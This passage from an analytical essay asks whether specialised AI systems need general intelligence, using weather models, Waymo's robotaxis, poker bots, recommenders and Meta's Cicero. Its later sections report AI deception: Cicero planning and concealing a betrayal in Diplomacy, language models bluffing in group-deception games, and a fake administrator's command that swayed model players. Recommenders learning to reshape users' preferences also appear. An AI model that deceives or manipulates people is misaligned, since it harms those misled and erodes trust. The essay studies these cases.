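Zhang and colleagues also made a broader comparison, using every case in 2018 and 2020 in which a place broke its record for heat, cold or wind. These included about 163,000 heat records in 2020 alone (a single heatwave can break records at many points on the grid). Most of the AI models they tested beat the leading European physics-based model on average weather, but on the records the physics-based model was more accurate than all of them at almost every forecast length. The AI models underestimated the heat in hot records and the cold in cold ones, and their errors grew almost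 in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. The researchers compare this to a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data.

Newer AI models forecast cyclones better than earlier ones did. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, compared several of them with the European centre's physics-based forecasts. The best, Google DeepMind's FGN, forecast the storm's position more accurately for about 90% of the 41 storms they scored from 2025. It still underestimated the strongest winds, but its predicted winds rose as pressure fell in almost the same way as in the reference data, so it had learned something about how cyclones are structured.

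*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a model, WeatherNext Cyclones, that also does well on intensity. For storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts had an average advantage of a day or more over those of leading operational models, so its three-day forecast was about as accurate as their two-day forecast. Its developers trained it on a database of past cyclones as well as on global weather, which made it more specialised than earlier models. These results don't show how well it would handle a storm stronger than any in that database.

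The physics-based models may be the most important part of this comparison because they are a counterexample to step 2, which says that edge cases require one of a few broad kinds of reasoning. They can forecast a heatwave hotter than any on record because the equations they solve still hold at higher temperatures. Yet they can only simulate the atmosphere, and they don't reason about people or themselves. Handling edge cases in weather requires a method that is valid throughout the domain, which physicists have already worked out.

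### Closed and open domains

These successes all came in domains with a fixed kind of input, a fixed kind of output and a fixed way of scoring the result. These features make a domain closed in practice. A chess program never has to decide whether to look at the chessboard or whether winning is the right goal. Even poker and Diplomacy, where success depends on other people, have fixed rules and a clear result, and a computer can check the proofs that mathematical systems write. In an open domain, some of these features are not fixed. During a flood, a hospital scheduler may need information that nobody planned to give it, such as the depth of the water in the basement, and people may disagree afterwards about whether its schedule was good.

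A domain can also be closed in one respect and open in another. A weather model always receives the same kinds of measurement, but a warming climate keeps producing values that weren't in its training data. Go has fixed rules and fixed input and output formats, but it has so many possible positions that even a superhuman program can fail to handle a whole class of them. So a closed domain can still contain edge cases. They are easier to deal with there, because a failure is clearly defined and developers can generate more examples of it.

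These systems are counterexamples to the older idea that any task hard enough to occupy the best human minds for a lifetime must require general intelligence, but not to the necessity reading for open domains.

### People supply the rest

A defender can reply that these systems do only one part of a job, and that people still use general intelligence to do the rest. AlphaFold doesn't choose which protein to study, notice that a prediction makes no chemical sense, or decide what to test next. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* describes how researchers use AlphaFold 2 to look for drugs. They use another program to fit candidate molecules into the predicted structure, score the results with formulas inspired by physics, and then do experiments. Forecasters similarly combine several models, and the developers of WeatherNext Cyclones improved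 one such combination by adding their model to it. When KataGo started losing to rings, people identified the problem and changed its training.

This is a fair description, and it was true of MYCIN too, but the reply changes the claim. The original argument was that a system built for one domain would have to become general as it improved. AlphaFold improved enormously and still needed biologists. If "capable enough" now means doing everything a biologist does, including choosing the questions and judging the answers, then the system has a broad job, and we should expect it to need broad abilities.

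The reply is stronger for jobs that sound narrow but may not be. Predicting how a protein folds stays narrow because biologists take over where the prediction ends. A system driving a car between two addresses with nobody at the wheel would get less help. It would have to respond to a fallen tree or a police officer's hand signals before anyone could rewrite its inputs.

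## Have self-driving cars needed general intelligence for rare situations?

The road is an open domain, even though driving sounds like a single job. Self-driving cars are also the best-documented test of the edge-case argument so far, because companies have run cars with nobody at the wheel for years and US regulators require them to report their crashes.

### The prediction

In *Edge Cases For Self Driving Cars*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks took his examples from his neighbourhood in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where one stopped vehicle can block a street. Whether the driver behind should honk depends on why the vehicle stopped. A gentle toot usually works on someone who is texting, and a plumber's van may need a loud one, but any toot would be rude to someone helping a frail person out of a car. Another time, roadworks closed the only legal turn at the end of Brooks's street, and he had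 to drive the wrong way down a one-way street to get out. He also asked how a car would know whether a person waving at it was a police officer or a teenager playing a prank. Brooks suspected that people would end up wanting cars "as intelligent as a human" to handle such cases.

Others made similar claims. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus described a Tesla that failed to recognise a person holding a stop sign in the middle of the road, a scene too unlike its training data. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote on Twitter in 2021 that generalised self-driving requires solving a large part of real-world AI, and that he hadn't expected it to be so hard. A forum post, *Is full self-driving an AGI-complete problem?*, adds that cars may also have to deal with hostile people, such as thieves who pose as road workers or drivers who box the car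 in.

One commenter on that post doubted that people handle these situations especially well either. Another pointed out that a car only has to make the kinds of decisions a person makes in a few seconds, which leaves out most of what a general intelligence could do.

A reader of Brooks's essay argued that developers can put every strange event their cars encounter into a simulator, then test each new version of the software on a thousand variations of it. In the remaining situations, the reader said, the car can avoid roads it can't handle or call a person for help. The reader added that people often fail in strange situations and we still let them drive, so a car only has to fail rarely enough. Brooks replied that he couldn't see what they disagreed about, since his point was that all this would take decades.

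In *AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019), Brooks argued that a machine with human-level general intelligence should be able to drive, so AGI must be at least as far off as self-driving cars. But he said that a self-driving car doesn't need general intelligence, and in the comments he was unsure whether even a car that could drive anywhere would need it. His claim is much weaker than the edge-case argument because it doesn't imply that driving requires general intelligence.

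The answer depends largely on where the car has to drive. Engineers grade driving automation on a scale from the standards body SAE International. A Level 4 car does all the driving and can bring itself to a safe stop if something fails, but it works only in certain areas or conditions. A Level 5 car could drive in all conditions. Today's driverless taxis are Level 4. Level 5 cars do not exist yet, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety report *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

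### Crash rates

If a self-driving car only has to beat the average human driver, Waymo seems to have succeeded. The company, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. In September it opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In October it added nearly 250 square miles of coverage (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). California had 1.53 million driverless rides in September, according to state data cited in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

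*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data*, an early study by Waymo's researchers (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues), compared the first 7.14 million driverless miles with human driving. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger's *Rise of the machines*, an independent study for the IIHS published in July 2026, analysed about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates from the IIHS study. The figures below are crashes per million miles.

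| Source and period | Type of crash | Waymo | People | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues, to October 2023 | Any injury | 0.41 | 2.80 | −85% |
| Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024 | Serious enough to report to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Crash rates in these studies are hard to compare because self-driving companies have to report even small bumps, while people leave about half of their crashes unreported. Teoh and colleagues read the companies' reports and judged that a reasonable person would have told the police about only 22% of the crashes. Waymo instead counts crashes with injuries or airbag deployments, and compares them with police records from the same counties. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most,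 and raises the human injury rate to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. Without that last correction, Waymo's injury crash rate would be about 74% lower than the human rate, instead of 82% lower.

Both comparisons have limitations. Waymo leaves freeways out of the human figures and can't adjust them for the time of day. The five areas in its data get little snow, and it hasn't yet published results for Denver, which gets plenty. In the IIHS study, Waymo's advantage was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin its rate was 4% higher than human drivers', though the sample was small. Still, the choice of method alone is unlikely to explain an overall advantage this large.

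Waymo's advantage over human drivers may not have much to do with rare situations. Its cars are never drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Their largest advantage is in collisions with other vehicles at intersections, which are among the most ordinary kinds of crash. They had 15 such crashes with injuries, compared with 404 expected at the human rate. A car can also keep its crash rate low by stopping in situations its software can't handle, since blocking a street doesn't count as a crash.

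Even 271 million miles isn't many for studying the rarest events. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, and about 40,000 people die on the roads, or one for every 80 million miles. At that rate, we would expect only three or four deaths over the distance Waymo had driven, too few for a useful comparison of fatal crashes. A situation that arises once in 100 million miles would have arisen about three times.

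So the crash data count against the necessity reading if "capable enough" means safer than the average driver within a service area. We would need different evidence if it means handling every odd situation as well as a sensible person does.

### What a car does when it is unsure

Waymo avoids many edge cases by choosing where its cars drive. It maps its service areas in detail and expands them gradually. This is like limiting the hospital scheduler to planned operations, except that emergencies still happen on city streets.

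If something fails, the car has to reach a safe state without help. Waymo's cars can keep driving after they lose their connection to the company, until they find a suitable place to pull over. A safe stop is harder for a car than for a warehouse robot, because a car that stops in the wrong place can block an ambulance.

The car can also ask a remote worker for help. In letters published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), robotaxi companies describe what these workers do. At Waymo, the simplest requests are to check whether a passenger has left the car or whether the car is clean. In harder cases, a worker can suggest a path around an obstacle, but the car still controls its steering and brakes and can reject the suggestion. One car waited before following a suggested path because it had detected a cyclist about to cross that path. A senior team deals with collisions and the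 police.

Other companies give their staff more control. Tesla's operators can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour if everything else has failed. Waymo has a tool that can move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but said in February 2026 that it had never used the tool outside training.

Companies mostly keep secret how often their cars request remote help. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, says that all seven companies it questioned refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene. Waymo would say only that requests per mile have fallen over time and that the car resolves the vast majority of them before anyone answers. In 2023, Kyle Vogt, then chief executive of Cruise, a General Motors company that has since closed its robotaxi service, wrote that its cars received remote assistance 2 to 4% of the time in complex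 urban areas.

Staffing gives a rough upper limit on how often the cars ask for help. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, which provided over 400,000 rides a week. That is one agent for every 43 cars, so the agents can't have been secretly driving them. But if each request took 30 seconds, 70 agents could answer 8,400 an hour, or between three and four per ride. The real number is probably much lower, but we can't tell from outside the company whether it is closer to one request per ride or one per hundred rides.

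Some of this help also becomes training data. Motional, another robotaxi company, told Markey's office that it can train its cars on paths that remote staff have reviewed. Once a person has worked out what to do in a strange situation, the next version of the software may be able to handle it without help.

### School buses

US drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. In 2025 a Waymo car approached such a bus from a side street, stopped, then steered around the front of the bus and drove down its other side while children were getting off (School Transportation News, *NHTSA Investigates Autonomous Waymo Rides After Illegal School Bus Passing*). NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, opened an investigation in October and judged it likely that similar incidents had already happened.

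In Austin, Texas, officials counted at least 19 cases of Waymo vehicles illegally passing school buses in one autumn. On 5 November, Waymo wrote to the school district that it had updated its software. The district recorded five more violations after that letter, according to School Bus Fleet, a trade magazine. In December, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software again.

The updates didn't end the problem. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives US accident investigators' preliminary findings on an incident in Austin one morning in January. An empty Waymo car on a wide road was the first vehicle to stop for an oncoming school bus. Three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent remote staff the question: "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited for a reply, a fourth car passed.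 An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, followed by the car behind it.

Nobody was hurt, and the investigators haven't yet determined why the agent gave the wrong answer. Markey's office argues that the case casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that another Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin in March.

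This failure doesn't fit the edge-case argument very well. School buses are common, and the rule is simple. The car seems to have lacked a reliable way to recognise the bus's signals and to remain stopped until the signals ended. Like KataGo's trouble with rings of stones, this is a gap in one specific skill.

A defender could reply that a person understands the purpose of the rule, which probably would have helped. Someone who knows that a child may run across the road would stay stopped even if unsure about the lights, and would question a stranger who told them to go. However, five other vehicles passed the same bus that morning, presumably driven by people who knew what school buses are for. The remote agent also had general intelligence and still gave the wrong answer.

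A collision in Santa Monica the same month better illustrates where understanding people might matter. According to Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision*, a student got out of a car in a queue near a school and ran into the road between two vehicles. A Waymo car travelling at 17 miles an hour braked but hit her. She was able to walk to the kerb. A remote agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. A driver who saw the queue might have expected children to get out and slowed down earlier, though many drivers wouldn't have.

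### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark across a large part of the city. Waymo cars stopped at junctions and stayed there, blocking traffic, until the company suspended its service.

Waymo published an explanation three days later. Its cars were already designed to treat a junction with a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 such junctions on the day of the power cut. But they sometimes requested confirmation from a remote agent before crossing. This precaution dated from the early days of the service, when a dark light was an isolated fault. During the power cut, so many cars sent requests at once that the agents fell behind, and the cars waited for replies in the middle of a traffic jam.

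If 700 cars request help at the same moment and 70 agents spend 30 seconds on each request, the last car waits five minutes. It may then have to request help again at the next junction.

A person who meets a second dark traffic light usually realises that the power is out, and isn't puzzled by the third. Step 2 of the argument refers to this sort of inference, which combines a fact about electricity with a fact about traffic lights and doesn't need to have been practised. Waymo's solution was to send its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. Its engineers made the inference once and built the result into the software. That should work for the next power cut, but it won't help with a different event that confuses every car in a city at once.

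### General models in cars

Several companies have also tried to give the cars some of this broad knowledge directly, using vision-language models. These networks are trained on large amounts of text and images and can answer questions about a picture.

In 2024, Waymo published EMMA, a research model built on Google's general-purpose model Gemini. EMMA takes camera images and simple directions, then writes out the path the car should follow as text. Its planning score rose by 6.7% when it had to describe the scene and explain its decision before writing the path. The researchers said EMMA wasn't ready to drive a car by itself because it could look at only a few frames of video at a time, didn't use lidar or radar, and needed a lot of computing power.

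In December 2025, Waymo described how it uses a similar component in its main driving system. One part combines data from all the sensors and reacts quickly, and a vision-language part, trained with Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. Waymo's example is a burning car beside an open lane. A system that only looks for free space might drive past the fire, but the vision-language part can signal that another route would be better. Waymo's large models are too slow to run in a car, so it uses them to train smaller ones that can. It gave no figures for how the cars would perform without the vision-language part.

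Nvidia's model Alpamayo-R1 (2025) writes a short explanation before it chooses a path, for example that it is slowing down because a cyclist is about to merge. On difficult scenes, its planned paths were up to 12% more accurate than those of a version that predicted paths without explanations, and it had fewer close encounters with other road users in simulation. In a test car, it could respond in about a tenth of a second. On releasing the model in January 2026, Nvidia mainly suggested that carmakers use it to train smaller models, as Waymo does with its own.

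The British company Wayve took a similar approach in LINGO-2 (2024), which can follow written instructions and explain what it is doing while it drives. Wayve tested it on public roads, mostly to show that one model could connect language with driving. Tesla said in October 2025 that it was adding reasoning to its software, but Musk's example was choosing a parking space, which would be useful but is not an edge case.

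General models can also help without running in the car. In February 2026, Waymo announced a simulator built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive scenes. The simulator can create sensor data for events Waymo's cars have almost never encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. This helps because a situation has to appear in training before it can shape the system. The broad knowledge is in the simulator, and the car only has to learn to drive in the simulated scenes.

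The published gains are modest. Planning scores usually measure how closely a model's path matches the one a human driver took, but a different path may be just as safe. None of these companies has published a comparison of crash rates with and without a general model, which would be the most direct test.

### Was the generality necessary?

Waymo's cars seem not to have needed Gemini to beat human drivers. They were already having 85% fewer injury crashes than people in the data that Kusano and colleagues analysed, which end in October 2023, before Google had released Gemini. The later figure of 82% comes from different areas and a revised human benchmark, so comparing the two doesn't show what Gemini added.

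These models don't support the training-pressure reading either, because their general abilities didn't come from practice at driving. Companies took models that had already learned from text and images on a wide range of subjects and trained them to drive.

Musk may mean something closer to that reading. In the forum thread, one commenter recalls him saying that Tesla had to make the car's intelligence much more general than it first expected, and that its humanoid robot, Optimus, would run on basically the same AI. A network trained only on driving that could also fold laundry would be strong evidence for transfer. But companies often reuse a design and train it again for each task, as DeepMind did with AlphaZero.

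Convenience explains the use of general models better than necessity does. Engineers could write one rule for burning cars and another for a mattress falling off a lorry, but a model trained on text about both already associates them with danger to some degree. If there are hundreds of thousands of kinds of rare road situation, using such a model could save an enormous amount of work. It may be the only practical way to cover them, though no published result establishes that yet.

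People still supply the general intelligence for the hardest cases. If Brooks's blocked street trapped a Waymo car today, the car would stop and request help, and a human agent might suggest a way out. The agent would also talk to police officers if they needed to speak to someone. Engineers work out why the software mishandled a school bus, and managers decide when a city is ready for service. A defender of the necessity reading can fairly say that the whole operation contains plenty of general intelligence. But there is only one agent for every 43 cars, and the software has become very good at driving without acquiring general intelligence itself.

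General intelligence seems most likely to be necessary for a Level 5 car, which would have to drive anywhere, in any weather, without calling a person for help. No company has built one. Until one does, the most useful evidence would be the number of requests for help per mile, which the companies refused to give Markey. If that rate keeps falling towards zero in cars that can only drive, the case that driving requires general intelligence will look weak even for Level 5. That case will look much stronger if the rate levels off and starts falling again only after a company adds a general model.

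## Does dealing with people require a general model of people?

A self-driving car can use how other pedestrians have moved to predict whether a pedestrian will step off the kerb, without any information about why this one wants to cross. The edge-case argument rests on the assumption that harder dealings with people require more than this kind of prediction. Its second step is that a system must reason about people's minds, and its third is that whatever does this reasoning will also work in other domains.

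Both steps depend on how much the system has to represent about people. A thin model of people consists of statistics about what they do in one kind of situation, such as how often they click on a certain headline. A broad model represents what people believe, want and know, and applies in many kinds of situation. Only a system with a broad model could use its knowledge of why nurses resent having leave cancelled to predict how tenants will react to a rent increase.

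### Poker

The poker programs that beat the best professionals have almost no model of their opponents, even though hidden cards and bluffing make the game seem to be about reading people.

They aim for a Nash equilibrium. This is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by switching while the others keep theirs. In rock-paper-scissors, this means choosing each option at random a third of the time. In a fair two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy will not lose on average, whatever the opponent does.

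Bluffing follows from the same logic. Suppose the pot holds $100 and a player bets another $100 with either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one. The opponent must pay $100 for a chance to win $200. If more than a third of these bets are bluffs, the opponent gains by always calling. If fewer than a third are, the opponent gains by always folding. A player who bluffs in a third of them leaves the opponent nothing to exploit. That fraction depends only on the sizes of the pot and the bet, so it is the same whether the opponent is a nervous amateur or a champion.

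Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, far too many to solve exactly. In *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (2018), Brown and Sandholm describe how their program Libratus approximated an equilibrium without records of human play. It grouped similar hands, considered only some bet sizes, and played against itself, starting with random moves. After each simulated hand, it calculated how much better or worse each alternative action would have done and added the difference to that action's running total, called regret. It then chose actions with higher regret more often.

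In a simplified version for rock-paper-scissors, suppose the program plays rock and loses to paper. Paper would have scored 1 point more and scissors 2 points more, so in the next round the program picks scissors two-thirds of the time and paper one-third. Over many rounds against itself, its average play approaches an even split among the three moves.

In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands of poker over 20 days against four professionals who specialised in the two-player game. It beat all four, winning an average of 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is a forced bet at the start of a hand). It also surprised them by often betting much more than was in the pot. These large bets came from self-play, without any information about human expectations, and people happened to be unprepared for them. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) instead interprets the bets as an AI exploiting patterns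 in human expectations.

Libratus did make some use of its opponents' behaviour. Each night it selected some of the opening bet sizes they had used most, from those it had only approximated, and calculated better responses to them. But Brown and Sandholm designed the method so that these responses would work against any opponent.

Their next program, Pluribus, played against five people at once. With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees against losing, partly because each player may be following a different equilibrium. According to Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019), Pluribus combined self-play with search anyway. Its model of other people was very simple. When it looked ahead, it assumed that each player would continue with either Pluribus's precomputed strategy or one of three variants that folded, called or raised more often.

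Pluribus also calculated what it would do with every hand it could hold, so that its bets wouldn't reveal its cards. This accounts for what opponents could infer, but the calculation uses only Pluribus's own strategy and no facts about how people think. In 10,000 hands against groups of five professionals, it won an average of 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 2.5. Its basic strategy took eight days to compute on a single server, which would have cost about $144 to rent.

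But these programs don't take full advantage of weak players, as *Learning to Play* (2026) points out. Against someone who always plays rock, the equilibrium strategy only breaks even, while a child would soon notice and switch to paper. Brown and Sandholm accepted this because a player who abandons the equilibrium to exploit someone can be exploited in turn. At a table of amateurs, a professional who reads people well might win more than Pluribus would.

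### Recommender systems

A recommender system chooses which videos, posts or products someone sees next. It has to learn this from data about people rather than by playing against itself, because no fixed rules determine what people will watch. But the data can be very limited.

A common method of recommending videos gives every user and every video a short list of numbers. To predict how long a user will watch a video, the system multiplies each of the user's numbers by the matching number for the video and adds up the results. If Ana's numbers are 2 and −1, a video with 3 and 1 scores 5, and a video with 1 and 4 scores −2, so the system shows Ana the first. Training adjusts all the numbers until the scores match what users clicked on or watched. The first number might come to track an interest in gardening without anyone labelling it. Larger systems use neural networks and more inputs,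 such as the time of day and the last few videos watched, but they still predict behaviour from earlier behaviour.

A model this thin can be enough to change what people want. Suppose Ana watches six minutes of each gardening video but only four minutes of her first video about celebrity feuds. Each feud video makes her watch the next one for a minute longer, up to a limit of ten minutes. A system that maximises the watch time of the next video will keep showing her gardening. But over 20 videos, feuds add up to 179 minutes and gardening to only 120, so a system that maximises total watch time can increase it by changing her tastes. Feuds give a higher total in any session of more than five videos.

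Micah Carroll and colleagues studied this incentive in 2022 with simulated users. They found that recommenders trained to maximise engagement over a long period could learn to shift users' preferences towards ones that were easier to satisfy. They specified how the simulated users' preferences changed, so the study doesn't measure how large the effect is in real services.

In Ana's case, the system needs only a record that people watch feud videos for longer after seeing other feud videos. It needs no concept of gossip or boredom, and nothing it has learned would help it negotiate with her. Keeping broad models of people out of AI systems, as some safety researchers propose, would therefore not stop those systems from influencing people.

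### Cicero

The board game Diplomacy requires more. Seven players control European powers just before the First World War and compete for territories called supply centres. Each turn they negotiate in private, then all submit their orders at once. Players need allies, because one player's units can support another's, but no promise is binding.

Self-play is a poor way to learn to deal with people, even when no conversation is involved. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports that an algorithm trained by self-play was superhuman in two-player versions of the game but did poorly in games with several people. Its play didn't fit what human allies expected. Similarly, two copies of a driving program could learn to avoid each other by both keeping left, which wouldn't work in a country where everyone keeps right. Programs that learn to talk by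 self-play can develop a code that people can't read.

The researchers, most of them at Meta, therefore trained their program, Cicero, on human games. They had records of about 125,000 games played online. Of these, 40,000 included conversations, which contained almost 13 million messages.

One part of Cicero predicts what each player will do, based on the board and the conversation. A network that only imitates human records is easily misled by false messages. Meta's *CICERO* (2022) gives the example of a player who writes that they are glad Cicero has agreed to move its unit out of Paris. In the records, such messages appear only after a real agreement, so the network might move the unit even if Cicero had not agreed to.

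Cicero corrects for this by assuming that players also pursue their own interests. It multiplies the imitation network's probability for each move by

exp(Q/λ)

and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Q is the value of the move to the player, and λ sets how closely the prediction sticks to human records. Suppose the records suggest that England will retreat with a probability of 80% and attack with a probability of 20%, but attacking is worth 1 point more to England. With λ = 10, the predicted chance of an attack is 22%. With λ = 1 it is 40%, and with λ = 0.25 it is 93%. Cicero repeats the calculation many times, because the value of each player's move depends on what the others do.

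A planner then picks the move that does best against these predictions while staying roughly consistent with Cicero's earlier messages. It passes this move and the desired move for the other player to a language model, which writes a message to match. Finally, filters discard messages that are nonsense, contradict the plan or would reveal too much to an enemy.

Cicero played 40 games in an online league in 2022, with five minutes for negotiation each turn. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game. Nobody had told the players that one of them was a program, and none of their in-game messages suggested that they suspected it.

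### Was Cicero honest?

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they controlled Cicero's dialogue to be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". When Cicero discussed its own move for the current turn, its language model worked from the move it actually planned to make.

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, looked through the game records and disagreed. In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to help England against any invasion there. Once England accepted, Cicero told Germany that the attack could begin. Cicero had planned the betrayal before it made the promise, so a change of mind can't explain it.

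*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) compared Cicero with people in 24 further games. Cicero broke a commitment in about 0.8% of its messages to people, against 1.5% for messages between people. These figures are rough, because only about half of the cases the researchers' software flagged were real. Cicero seems to have been more honest than its opponents, though not as honest as its makers suggested. Yet people suspected that 14% of its messages were lies, twice the rate for messages from other people.

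*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) argues that Cicero's deception was a by-product of pursuing a goal through conversation in a game where revealing hostile plans puts players at a disadvantage. Such deception takes little understanding. One of Cicero's filters predicts how everyone would move after a given message, and drops the message if Cicero's plan would then be worth less. This hides an attack from its victim without any representation of trust or betrayal.

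### What the broad training added

Cicero's makers had millions of messages from Diplomacy games, but they still started with a 2.7-billion-parameter language model trained on text from the internet, and only then trained it on those messages. This is some evidence that dealing with people requires something broad.

But the conversation may not have contributed much to Cicero's success. Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 180 games in which all seven players were copies of Cicero, three of which could send messages. The most useful kind of messaging gained a player about 0.2 supply centres, too few to distinguish from no effect. Playing as France instead of Russia gained 2.8. In the 24 games with people, Cicero won 20 but wasn't very persuasive. When it suggested a move that a person hadn't planned, the person adopted it 11% of the time, compared with 21% for suggestions from other people.

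These results suggest that Cicero won mainly through planning and limited predictions of other players' moves. They don't show that it could have won without sending messages. The copies of Cicero could predict each other well without talking, but people might have refused to ally with a player who never replied.

Broad training didn't make Cicero a general negotiator either. Meta acknowledged that Cicero could only play Diplomacy. It modeled conversations only in terms of players' moves in the current turn, not how a message might affect a relationship over a whole game. Any breadth its language model had came from internet text, so Cicero doesn't support the idea that practice in a domain full of people *produces* a broad model of them.

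### General language models at the table

Newer language models can play Diplomacy without special training. In March 2025, *SPIN-Bench* found that only three of the models it tested could finish even a minimal version of the game. Later that year, *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues) reported many general models playing full games with negotiation. The researchers helped the models by describing the board in text and listing each unit's legal moves and nearby enemies.

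Larger models generally did better, and game scores correlated fairly well (0.65) with the models' positions in a general chatbot ranking. This suggests that general ability helps. However, each model played against six copies of one small language model, so its score may have had little to do with understanding people. The game engine also rejected 6 to 14% of the models' orders as invalid.

The persuasion tests show why the choice of opponent matters. Duffy and colleagues set up a position in which every other player considered Turkey an enemy, then told the model playing Turkey to win them over. Lies and apologies worked better than reasoned argument or appeals to fairness. A fake administrator's command ordering the other players to obey Turkey, which a person would probably have dismissed, worked about as often as the best of these methods and shifted the players' attitudes more than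 twice as much.

General models have also become good at group deception. Patel (2026), in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, describes matches of *Blood on the Clocktower*, a party game in which a secret evil team has to invent a consistent story while the other players try to expose it. The models coordinated elaborate bluffs and uncovered each other's, though they were weaker at long-term strategy. These models too played only against other models.

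Other developers still build specialised programs. *DipLLM* (2025) started with a general language model and trained it to choose Diplomacy moves. It slightly outperformed the other programs tested, including Cicero, in games against an older Diplomacy program. *Cognitive team models in press Diplomacy* (Lapso, Peterson and Miller, 2026) describes agents that explicitly represent the other players and use those representations to predict who will join or leave a coalition. The representations are still meant to predict behaviour within one game.

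### What happens when people change their behaviour?

In these cases, when the rules were fixed and the game had a clear score, a system needed only a simple statistical model of people, or none at all. For open conversation, developers have so far relied on broad training, probably because so many rare situations can come up. According to Park and colleagues, when Cicero's servers went down for ten minutes during a game and a player asked where it had been, it gave an excuse that no record of Diplomacy moves would supply, saying it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

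A defender of the argument can object that thin models of people work only until people adapt to them. Suppose nurses discover that the hospital's scheduler gives fewer night shifts to anyone who often reports sick at short notice. Some may start reporting sick more often, and the scheduler's records will then describe how nurses behaved before they made this discovery.

This problem has occurred with AI systems that beat top players at the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II. Brown and Sandholm note that people learned to beat these systems as they gained experience against them. They suggest this was because the systems' training wasn't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. In a two-player game like these, an exact equilibrium strategy would not have this weakness, because it doesn't rely on opponents behaving as they did before. Pluribus also lacked that guarantee, but its winnings stayed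 fairly steady over 12 days, which suggests that the professionals didn't find a way to exploit it.

Cicero also coped with one such change. Its first opponents didn't know they were playing a program, but Wongkamjan and colleagues warned theirs. By the end of a game, these players could usually tell which of the others were Cicero. They marked about 5% of their messages to it as lies, compared with 2% of their messages to each other. Cicero still won most of the games, perhaps because its predictions already allowed for players breaking their word when it benefited them. But a few games may not have given people enough time to find its weaknesses.

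Developers can also retrain a thin model when people's behavior changes. This works well for a recommender system, which gets new data every minute and loses little from a bad guess. But a hospital might have one strike in ten years, and the strike would be over by the time the scheduler had data on it. A broad model would be most useful in cases like this, since it could learn from text about thousands of strikes elsewhere and how they ended. The hospital could get such a model by building its scheduler on a general language model, but nothing in these cases suggests that the scheduler would develop one from its own rotas.

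## Must a specialised system reason about its own reasoning?

When the flood cut the hospital scheduler's computing time from three hours to ten minutes, the scheduler seemed to need the last ability in step 2, reasoning about its own reasoning. That phrase can mean deciding how long to compute, recognising when an answer is unreliable, or improving one's own methods. These abilities require very different amounts of intelligence.

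### Deciding how long to compute

In 1991 Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald set out a theory of when a system should stop thinking and act. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines the theory's central quantity, the value of computation, as the expected improvement in a decision from further computing, minus a penalty for that computing. The system should keep computing as long as some computation has a positive value, and then act.

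Suppose the scheduler has a safe plan worth 60 points and a rival plan that it has assessed only roughly. The rival has a 25% chance of being worth 80 points and a 75% chance of being worth 40. If the scheduler had to choose now, it should take the safe plan. If it simulates the rival first, it can switch whenever the rival turns out to be better, which gives an average of

0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 60 = 65

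The simulation therefore improves the decision by 5 points. If each minute of delay loses 2 points, a one-minute simulation has a net value of 3 points and a three-minute simulation −1. If the rival could never score more than 60, simulating it would waste time, however uncertain its exact score. The flood forecast was valuable for the same reason, but here the information comes from the system's own computing.

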